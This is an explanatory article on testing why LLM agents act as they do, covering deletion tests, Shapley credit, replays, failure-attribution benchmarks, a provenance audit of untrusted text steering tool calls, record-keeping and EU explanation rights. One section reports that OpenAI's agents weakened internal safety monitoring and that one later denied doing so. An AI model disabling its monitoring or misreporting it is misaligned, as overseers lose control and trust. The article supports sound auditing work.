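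Even a unanimous label reflects only what careful readers see in the record, a limit that A3Bench shared. Labels can also follow a pattern unrelated to the cause, such as a tendency to blame the last step. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on rules that ignore the content of the run. They use half of the runs to find whether always choosing the first, middle or last step matches the labels most often, then compare the method with that rule on the other half. None of the methods they tested beat the rule when the agent had given up, but several published systems clearly outperformed such rules on other data.

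### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the passages that a method ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. It needs no labels, but it favors methods that also use deletion.

Suppose an agent's context contains two copies of an instruction to pay a refund and a record of the customer's membership. The score is 5 if at least one copy is present, plus 1 for the membership. The agent pays if the score exceeds 4.5, so the membership never changes the decision.

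| | Leave-one-out credit for the score | Shapley credit for the score |
|---|---|---|
| First copy of the note | 0 | 2.5 |
| Second copy of the note | 0 | 2.5 |
| Membership | 1 | 1 |

If the test deletes only the top-ranked item, leave-one-out does better than the Shapley ranking. It ranks the membership first, and deleting the membership lowers the score by 1, while deleting one copy of the note changes nothing. No ranking can beat leave-one-out on this test, because it ranks items by exactly the quantity that the test measures. If the test deletes the top two items, the Shapley ranking does better. Its top two are both copies of the note, and deleting them lowers the score from 6 to 1 and stops the payment. The top two under leave-one-out are the membership and one copy, and deleting those lowers the score only to 5, so the agent still pays.

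When the target is the decision itself, the single-deletion test returns zero for every ranking, right or wrong, because the copies of the note are redundant. Keeping only the top-ranked item is more informative here, because one copy of the note is enough for a refund and the membership alone is not.

### Replays that don't match the original

Rerunning the agent with a different action tests a causal claim directly, provided that the replay starts from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how easily such a test can go wrong. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, restored each state five times, and continued with a fixed rule instead of a language model.

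The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshots hadn't recorded how far the random number generator had advanced, so all five copies restarted from the same wrong position. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the generator's position too, every copy matched the original.

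Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed this fault, nor would comparing final results, which were the same in every case. No model took part, so it is unclear how much such differences would change a real agent's behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp still recommend that anyone who uses replay to explain an agent should report how often an unedited replay matches the original.

The agent's edited history may also no longer match its environment. If an investigator removes a mistaken refund from the history but leaves it in the shop's database, the replay shows how the agent responds to the edited text when the shop has already paid the money back. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before it happened.

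### Do training scores find the steps that mattered?

Developers who train agents often score each step, because a final success or failure gives little guidance about individual actions. In the August 2026 version of *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang used replay to test whether three such scores identify the steps that affected the outcome.

The agent, Qwen2.5-7B, completed 50 runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step, Zhang reran the recorded action at least three times. Zhang also drew four different actions from the same model and ran each of them to the end at least three times. The effect of a step is

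A = success rate after the recorded action − success rate after the alternatives.

The environment reproduced the recorded steps in all 20,538 reruns. About 30 percent of the 1,768 steps with complete results had a nonzero effect.

The first of the three scores came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge. The second came from HCAPO, a published training method that shows the agent's own model the outcome and computes a ratio from the probabilities the model then gives to its action. The third was the model's plain confidence in its action. As a control, Zhang shuffled the scores among the steps of each run, which keeps the same numbers but breaks their connection to the steps. The table gives the results for the first two scores, with 95 percent intervals.

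| | Judge | Outcome-conditioned ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank correlation with the measured effects | 0.11 (0.03 to 0.17) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.08) |
| Interval for the shuffled scores | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.11 |
| Agreement on the direction of the effect (chance is 50%) | 60% (52 to 68) | 51% (46 to 55) |

Neither score picked out the steps with an effect more often than chance would, and the model's confidence did no better. The 13.1 percent of steps where the model was least confident included 11.9 percent of the steps with an effect, about what a random selection of the same size would include.

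Zhang concludes that none of the scores identifies the steps that matter. That may be slightly too strong for the judge, whose correlation was above zero and whose agreement on direction was above chance. Zhang treats the judge as no better than the shuffled scores because their intervals overlap. Zhang fixed that rule in advance, but overlapping intervals don't show that two quantities are equal. The judge's scores seem to contain a weak signal that is of little use for finding decisive steps.

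The evidence against the outcome-conditioned ratio is clearer. The ratio mostly tracked how predictable the action was, with a median rank correlation of 0.75, and had no remaining relation to the measured effects once Zhang accounted for predictability. In one run, the agent tried to pick up the same cloth four times in a row. The scorer's confidence in the repeated attempts exceeded 0.9999, because a model stuck in a loop is very predictable. The ratio also failed when Zhang repeated the audit with Llama 3.1 8B.

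The replays limit these conclusions. At 1,184 steps, every rerun failed, whichever action the agent took. Three failures in three runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 63 percent, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. A measured effect of zero at one of these steps therefore doesn't mean that step had no influence.

A nonzero effect can also be noise, because Zhang counted any difference in success rates. Suppose every action at a step leads to success half the time, so the choice of action makes no difference. Three reruns of the recorded action and twelve of the alternatives would still show different success rates 91 percent of the time. Few steps were this uncertain, since reruns of the recorded action all ended the same way at 86 percent of steps. Still, this noise lowers the correlation for any score, even a perfect one, so the audit can rule out a strong signal more easily than a weak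 one.

Zhang also had to leave out 13 percent of Qwen's steps and 27 percent of Llama's, because the model didn't produce four different alternatives. For Qwen, these were mostly the steps where its choice was most certain. The audit covers two small models in one environment with a yes-or-no outcome. When Zhang trained agents with different scores, none reliably beat the untrained model, but the experiment could detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more.

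### Ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals

Most benchmarks of this kind cover only failures, but *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), also covers refusals and actions that carry out the user's task. They collected 1,351 runs from three existing test suites and divided each into components, such as a user message, a memory or a tool call with its result. The annotation marks the action to be explained and one earlier component as its primary cause. For some unsafe actions, it also marks an attack chain, through which the attacker's influence spread, and an execution chain, through which the agent carried out the harm.

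A language model helped write the labels. Software checked that each cause came before its effect, and another language model checked that the labels fit the definitions. Chen and colleagues say people also reviewed the labels, but they don't describe that review or report how often annotators agreed. They acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

They tested leave-one-out and the method of Qian and colleagues, which reveals the history piece by piece. The table shows how often each method ranked the labeled cause first. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often it would be right to always name the component just before the action.

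| Behavior | Runs tested | Piece by piece | Leave-one-out | Always the previous component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary action | 409 | 62% | 37% | 29% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% | 36% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% | 50% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% | 38% |

Overall, revealing the history piece by piece did no better than the rule that reads nothing. Its one clear success was on ordinary actions, where a rule that always names the user's request would probably also do well, since these actions carry out that request. Leave-one-out beat the rule that reads nothing for all three behaviors. However, when at least one component came between an ordinary action and its cause, leave-one-out found the cause only 12 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for revealing the history piece by piece. This is probably because later steps repeat what the user asked for, so the action remains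 likely after the request is removed.

The chains also show that neither method is better in general. In one test suite's runs, the top three components under leave-one-out included an average of 64 percent of the execution chain but only 21 percent of the attack chain. For gradual revelation, the figures were 26 and 47 percent. Leave-one-out seems better at finding the steps that carried out the harm, and gradual revelation better at finding how the attacker prepared it, though gradual revelation didn't do better on attack chains in every suite.

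### Finding the wrong step in Who&When

In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, the best-known benchmark for finding the step responsible for a failure. It contains failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and experts labeled the decisive error in each log. The best method at the time found the right step in only 14.2 percent of cases.

Scores have risen a lot since then. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted recent models to name the step that caused the failure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used the older GPT-4o in a system that traces errors backward from the failure, then prompts the model to identify the correction that would have made the run succeed.

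| | Algorithm-generated runs (about 9 steps) | Hand-crafted runs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19% | 4% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 50% | 33% |
| Best result from Zheng and colleagues | 52% (GPT-5.6 Terra) | 39% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

The last two rows aren't strictly comparable. The percentages from Zheng and colleagues are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 runs, about half the benchmark, so one run changes the hand-crafted score by 3.6 points. Still, asking a newer model directly seems to work about as well as an elaborate system built around an older one.

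Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier found the marked step in 48 percent of the algorithm-generated runs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14 percent. They conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. But the classifier learned from other labeled runs, so it could also have picked up regularities in the labels, such as where in a run the marked step tends to be. Comparing it with the positional rules of Naagarajan and Streif would help show how much of its accuracy comes from such regularities.

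These scores measure agreement with experts, although Who&When defines the decisive error as one whose correction would have made the run succeed. The experts judged this by reading the run, as does the system by Liao and colleagues. *VERSE* (2026), which replays coding agents, reports that reading a run is far more reliable for identifying the kind of failure than for finding the step where it happened.

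### What disagreement means

Different methods often disagree about the same decision. The comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite found only a modest correlation between the methods' rankings. For the refund agent, leave-one-out gives the customer's request no credit, the Shapley value gives it 5/12, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. All three figures are correct because they measure different things. Disagreement points to an error only if the methods use the same target, baseline and rule for dividing credit. For example, two estimates of the same Shapley value should converge as the number of runs grows.

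One case from Canale and Soulis contains both kinds of disagreement. An agent handled a claim for late deliveries in 44 steps and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one correction. Nine rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five when it repeated its original action. Two others had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five continuations, compared with none when it repeated its original action. Another changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with three successes in five with its original action.

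The email and the overlooked order are both defensible answers, because correcting either one can make the run succeed. The refund appears to be a wrong answer, though five continuations is a small sample. A reader who had only the three diagnoses couldn't have told which of them were defensible.

Some disagreement between models is due to chance. Two different models chose the same step 62 percent of the time, but a single model asked twice chose the same step only 74 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that the models chose the right step. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model but came eighth in repairing failures, although the differences between models were too small to establish a ranking.

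A method can also be stable without explaining the decision being studied. Chaduvula and colleagues found that attribution methods ranked the features of a text classifier consistently, with a correlation of 0.86. When applied to agents, the same methods could show which behaviors were associated with success across many runs, but not which rule an agent had broken in a particular run.

### A minimum set of checks

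Anyone who reports an attribution for an agent's action should do at least the following.

1. State the target, the alternative action and the baseline. "The late parcel caused the refund" could refer to the decision or to its probability, and "late" could be compared with "on time" or with no information.
2. Rerun the unedited case and report how often it reproduces the recorded action. In a replay with tools, compare the restored run with the original step by step, not just at the end.
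3. Make the change that the explanation implies and run the agent on it. A claim that a passage mattered should predict what happens without it, as in CHIVE's prediction test. Editing a passage that received little credit provides a useful comparison.
4. If no single deletion changes the choice, delete passages in groups and test whether the highly credited ones are enough on their own.
5. Compare the method with something that ignores the content, such as always naming the last step, or the method's own scores in shuffled order.
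6. Report the number of runs, the uncertainty of each difference, the smallest effect that the test could have detected, and any cases left out.

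## What can an auditor conclude from each kind of explanation?

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. One agent later denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission. OpenAI thought they might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Both cases arose during internal coding tasks, and OpenAI did not count them among its most severe incidents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

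OpenAI has the weights of its own models, so limited access can't be the only difficulty. "Why did the agent do this?" also combines several questions that need different tests, and a correct answer to one can be wrong for another. An investigator might ask whether the agent would have acted differently without a particular instruction, whether that instruction alone would have been enough, which step to change, or whether the agent would do the same thing again.

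### Matching the test to the question

The table lists a suitable test for each question and roughly how much computation it takes for a history of 40 passages or steps. The estimates for the first three tests assume that the agent always makes the same choice in the same context. If it samples its actions, detecting a 20-point shift in the refund rate for each of 40 deletions takes about 4,000 runs instead of 41.

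| Question | Test | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this passage make the difference? | Delete or replace it and rerun the agent | The context, and a way to run the same model | 41 runs for all single deletions, 780 more for all pairs |
| Was it enough? | Keep it and remove other passages | The same | One run for each combination tested |
| How much did each passage contribute? | Shapley values | The same | About 3,900 runs for 100 random orders |
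| Which step should we fix? | Replace the action at that step, continue the run, and compare with repeating the original action | The saved state at each step and a copy of the environment | 400 continuations, at ten per step |
| Would the agent do it again? | Rerun the unedited case | The context, the same model version and the same settings | 30 runs or more |
| Where did this value come from? | Trace it with gradients from a small open-weight model | The text of the run | Two forward passes and one backward pass, with no runs of the agent |
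| What inside the model carried the choice? | Activation patching | The model's weights | One forward pass per patch |

Each test supports a narrow conclusion and invites a broader one that doesn't follow.

| Test | Valid conclusion | Tempting but invalid conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The choice did or did not depend on this passage while everything else was in place | A passage whose deletion changed nothing played no part |
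| Keeping only some passages | They were enough in the contexts tested | They would be enough in any context, or the other passages had no influence |
| Shapley values | This is the passage's average contribution, for one target and one baseline | Deleting a passage with a share of 5/12 would prevent 5/12 of the refunds |
| Replacing a step | This correction makes the failure less likely | The original action was the only mistake |
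| Rerunning the case | The agent makes this choice at about this rate in this context | It does so at the same rate in other contexts |
| Gradient trace | A careful reader would probably name this passage as the source | The agent would have acted differently without it |
| Activation patching | This activation can change the choice between these two prompts | The same component decides other requests |

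Rerunning the unedited case first can make the other tests unnecessary. If the agent pays the refund in only 3 of 100 runs, this payment was largely due to chance, and no passage will explain why it happened on that day. Shapley values are worth computing only when someone needs to know each cause's share of the effect, for instance to rank the same causes across many cases.

Even if the agent issues a refund in all 30 runs of one case, an auditor learns little about the next customer, whose message and history will differ. The auditor has to rerun a sample of other cases to find out whether the agent has a general habit. OpenAI could repeat its two coding tasks to see how often the agents weaken the monitoring in those tasks, but it would need other tasks with similar instructions to learn how widespread the behavior is.

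One action may also need more than one explanation. When the airline agent cancels a reservation, Liu and colleagues trace the decision to the airline's policy and the user's confirmation, but they trace the reservation number to the user's original request.

### Clearing a cause too early

In the refund case, the agent still pays after any single fact is deleted, so leave-one-out seems to show that none of the facts was responsible. If an auditor concludes that the high ratings for past refunds did no harm, and the shop leaves them in the agent's memory, the next long-standing member with a late parcel will get a refund without asking, because those three facts together are enough for the agent to pay.

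Deleting the ratings shows only that the agent would have paid *this* customer without them. Before concluding that a passage had no influence, an auditor should also delete it together with others, starting with those that seem to favor the same decision. Testing the ratings by themselves is not enough here, because they don't produce a refund on their own either.

### Reading a share as a forecast

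The customer's request has a Shapley value of 5/12 for the refund decision, but the agent would pay just as often if such customers had not asked, because the other three facts are enough. An auditor would therefore be wrong to tell the shop that refunds would fall by about 42 percent without the request. If the ratings and the late parcel were both missing, the agent would never pay, even though their shares add up to only 1/2.

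The share is an average over partial contexts, while the shop is asking about one change to the full context. The auditor can answer with a single run that makes exactly that change. If the shop is considering several changes at once, the auditor has to test them together.

### Influence and permission

Even a correct account of what influenced an action doesn't show whether the agent's rules permitted that influence. A shop might let the delivery record determine whether a customer gets a refund, but not let the customer's own estimate determine the amount. Attribution can measure both influences, but an auditor needs the shop's rules to tell which one was allowed.

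*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines influence and permission separately. In its main example, a user asks an agent to email a contract to Alice. The context contains a trusted directory entry, an outdated memory and an untrusted note that names other recipients. The agent may choose the right address and still be sensitive to the wrong text. For example, if the directory lookup failed, the outdated memory could determine where the contract goes.

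They label every passage separately for the tool and for each argument, because a passage can matter to one and not another. An old address has no bearing on whether to send an email, but it could be used as the recipient in place of the correct one. A passage is *valid* for a given part of the call if the rules let it determine that part and it supports the correct answer. It is *invalid* if the rules don't let it determine that part and it supports a different answer. Nearly everything else counts as neutral, including an unauthorized passage that supports the correct answer.

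Liao and colleagues wrote 250 of the audit's 450 tasks and adapted the other 200 from two tool-use benchmarks. Each task has eight removable passages and three targets (one tool to choose and two arguments to fill in), for a total of 1,350 targets.

The main experiment adds one sentence to the context and changes only its stated source. In one task, the correct tool exchanges items. The added sentence either supports this choice (the customer requests an exchange) or contradicts it (the agent should cancel the order instead). Each sentence appears once labeled as trusted and current, and once labeled as untrusted and external.

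Across five open-weight models, changing the label changed the tool or argument in 5.4 percent of cases with a contradicting sentence and 1.7 percent of cases with a supporting one. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points in Qwen3-4B to 8.7 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

A model that pays attention to sources should treat a trusted contradiction differently from an untrusted one, so these are not error rates. Most of the changes were improvements. Marking the contradicting sentence as untrusted turned 4.0 percent of actions from wrong to correct and 1.2 percent from correct to wrong. The 4.0 percent figure is debatable, because Liao and colleagues kept the same correct answer when a trusted source contradicted it, and an agent that followed that source may have acted reasonably.

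A more direct test shows that the models didn't completely ignore text they had no permission to use. Their error rate was 6.7 percent without the added sentence and 9.5 percent with a contradicting sentence marked as untrusted. The influence is clearer in the scores. In the four models where Liao and colleagues measured it, a contradicting sentence lowered the correct answer's score by 2.08 when labeled "trusted" and by 1.10 when labeled "untrusted", so the "untrusted" label removed only about half of the sentence's effect.

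The 9.5 percent error rate was measured with a written policy on which sources the agent may rely on. Without the policy, the rate was 14.9 percent. The policy helped some models much more than others. It lowered the rate from 20.8 to 2.7 percent in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B but did not help DeepSeek-V2-Lite. An operator who adds such a policy to the agent's instructions therefore still has to test whether it works.

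### When a correct action rests on the wrong text

In another experiment, Liao and colleagues tested for unauthorized influence that a correct action can hide. They ran each model on the full context, then without one valid passage, and then without that passage and all the invalid ones. In 2.4 percent of 12,120 comparisons, the model was right the first time, wrong the second and right again the third. The rate ranged from 0.5 to 4.1 percent across models.

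In one such case, a user had authorized two bags for a flight, but memory held an old preference for four. Qwen3-4B chose two with the full context, four when the authorization was removed, and two again when both were removed. Deleting only the old preference would presumably not have changed the choice, so leave-one-out would have shown no effect from it.

This shows that the old preference could determine the answer once the authorization was missing, but it doesn't prove that the preference influenced the original answer. The result still matters to an operator, because lookups fail and users leave out information. It also doesn't follow that 2.4 percent of an agent's correct actions depend on unauthorized text. In most tasks the third run removed several invalid passages at once, so the pattern doesn't identify which one was responsible. A context with missing evidence may also no longer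 have one clearly correct answer.

The same experiment shows why a Shapley value is a poor substitute for testing a removal. With one valid passage already removed, removing the invalid ones changed the action in 24.6 percent of comparisons. A measure based on Shapley interactions ranked a case with a change above one without a change 81 percent of the time. The removal's effect on the score, which is simpler to compute, did so 85 percent of the time. Combining the two raised the figure to 87 percent, so the interactions added a little information.

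The interaction measure also couldn't separate the effect of a passage's authorization from the effect of its content. When parts of the context were missing, it gave unauthorized passages that contradicted the answer more weight than chance would predict. But this excess disappeared when Liao and colleagues compared these passages with others that also contradicted the answer. A high score may therefore mean only that a passage disagrees with the answer. Changing the source label but not the words avoids this problem.

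Several limits apply to all of these figures. Three outside annotators relabeled 300 of the 1,350 targets using the same four labels, and they agreed 67 percent of the time. On the simpler question of whether a passage was invalid, they agreed 85 percent of the time (0.63 after correcting for chance). Their consensus matched the original labels in 79 percent of cases. The 2.4 percent figure depends on the original labels, so different annotators might have produced a somewhat different figure.

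The source label was also a line of text in the prompt. A deployed agent more often has to infer the source from where the text arrived, such as a tool result or a memory, and the experiment didn't test that. Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting evidence, so the percentages don't estimate how often such errors happen in practice. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may behave differently.

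A shop could run a small version of this audit on its refund agent. It would first list which sources may determine the decision and which may determine the amount. It could then present the same statement about a late parcel as a courier's record in some runs and as the customer's claim in others. If the agent pays equally often in both cases, it isn't distinguishing between the sources, regardless of its instructions.

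### What to save before anything goes wrong

Most of these tests require rerunning the agent, so they depend on what the operator recorded at the time. An operator who wants to be able to explain an action later should save the following for every step:

- The exact context that the model received, including the standing instructions, memories and earlier reasoning, in their original order. The conversation visible to the customer is not enough.
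- The tool schemas (the names, descriptions and argument formats of all available tools), along with any setting that required or forbade a call. When Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", the name came from the description of a tool that it didn't call.
- Every tool result, including error messages, so that a replay can return the same result if the agent makes the same call.
- The model's raw output, and the token probabilities if the interface returns them. These take little space, and nobody can recover them once the model is no longer available.
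- The exact version of the model and of the surrounding application, because a filter or threshold in the application may have decided the outcome.
- The sampling settings, such as temperature, and the random seed where the software provides one.
- The state of the environment, such as the order database before the action. In a simulation, this includes the position of the random number generator.

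The record determines which questions an auditor can still answer. With only the text of the run, an auditor can trace where a value first appeared but can't test whether it mattered. With the full context, the tool schemas, the model version and the settings, the auditor can delete passages, estimate Shapley values and measure how often the choice recurs. To find the step to fix, the auditor also needs the saved environment. If saving the environment at every step is impractical, an operator could at least save it before irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions.

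The seed is worth saving even for a hosted model, where reusing it doesn't guarantee an exact replay. If a replay with the same seed differs from the original, the auditor can rule out a different seed as the reason.

### What closed models hide

An outside auditor of a closed model cannot use activation patching or compute gradients on the model that acted, and often cannot see its token probabilities. The auditor can still delete passages, keep passages on their own, or compute Shapley values, but without token probabilities, these methods can only use the visible choice as their target.

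An auditor who can only count an agent's choices needs many runs to detect a small effect. Suppose that deleting a passage lowers the probability of a tool call from 99 to 95 percent. If the first token decides between a call and a reply, an auditor who can see the token probabilities could read this drop from one pass through each version of the context. Counting choices would take about 280 runs of each version. An auditor who did fewer runs would see the same call nearly every time and might conclude that the passage had no influence.

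Repetition is a poor sign of correctness too. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agreement among five samples could identify correct calls in the models that nearly always repeated themselves. Agreement ranked a correct call above an incorrect one only 57 to 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The log-probabilities of a small open-weight model did so 72 to 77 percent of the time.

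On difficult coding tasks, one model's own stated confidence scored 60 percent, while a large open-weight scorer reached 83 percent. However, the method failed on τ²-Bench, where the typical error is leaving out a necessary action, because it scores only the calls that the agent makes.

For the provenance audit, Liao and colleagues tried a substitute test on two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by asking each model to choose between fixed answers. The test separated high-scoring cases from low-scoring ones only in GPT-4o-mini. An auditor who wants more may have to ask the provider to run the internal tests, and then has to trust the provider's report or get permission to check it.

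The provider of a closed model may also retire the version that made a decision. An auditor can then rerun the saved context only on a different model. That may help in deciding whether the current agent is safe to keep, but it can't establish why the old one acted. A contract that keeps old versions available for some time would help with disputes that begin months after the action.

### The right to an explanation of an automated decision

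EU law requires an explanation for some decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" to which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitled her. Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret.

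The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of how the automated process works and of the result it produced in their case. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their personal data the process used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this requirement. The explanation is required even when the system is complex.

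For a credit profile like this one, the Court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. If an agent refused a customer's refund, the operator might explain that the agent would have paid if the delivery record had shown the parcel as late. The operator has to run the agent on the changed record first, since an untested guess doesn't describe the procedure actually applied.

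Shapley values fit the ruling less well. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and an Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand her score. Four equal Shapley shares could leave a customer in a similar position, because they don't show whether the agent needed all four facts or just one of them.

The explanation also has to concern the actual decision. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information suggesting that her credit was very good, although the phone company had refused her because of poor credit. The Court held that if her actual profile differed from this, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the procedure behind the actual result. By the same reasoning, an operator probably can't rely on an agent's own account of its motives, or on gradients from a stand-in model, without checking them against the agent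 that made the decision.

The ruling doesn't address agents that sample their actions. If the same data would have led to a refund in 60 percent of runs, it would be misleading to tell a refused customer only which facts could have changed the result. It would seem fair to also explain that another run on the same data might have led to a refund.

Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. An authority may therefore receive the full technical record, while the customer receives a short explanation based on it.

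This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The phone contract cost only €10 a month, so a small sum doesn't seem to rule out a significant effect. But the Court wasn't asked where the threshold lies, so it is uncertain whether refusing a €40 refund would be significant enough.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, available on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, adds a right to an explanation that can also apply when a human makes the final decision. It covers decisions that a deployer (an organization that uses an AI system) bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must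 then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so for fully automated decisions the GDPR is still the first place to look.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application and did not change Article 86, so the article formally already applies. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the same regulation postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

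The Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The duty to explain the AI system's *role* requires a different kind of test from tests of the context. If an employee decides after reading an agent's recommendation, the auditor needs to know how much the recommendation affects the employee's decision. The most direct test is to have employees decide comparable cases with and without a recommendation. Records of how often employees overrule the agent are easier to collect but harder to interpret, because an employee who always agrees may have reached the same view independently.

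Tested counterfactuals again seem the best fit for explaining the *main elements* of the decision. If several changes would each have reversed the decision, the deployer should report more than one, or the person may think only one would have worked. When there are many facts, Shapley values could help the deployer choose which to mention first, provided it then tests how those facts affect the decision.

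The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations should go further and tell people enough to recognize a violation of their rights and respond to it. It wants deployers to disclose the system's purpose and the specific data used, among other things. A customer who learns that old refund ratings affected a decision would still need to know whether the agent had permission to use them to tell whether that was a violation.
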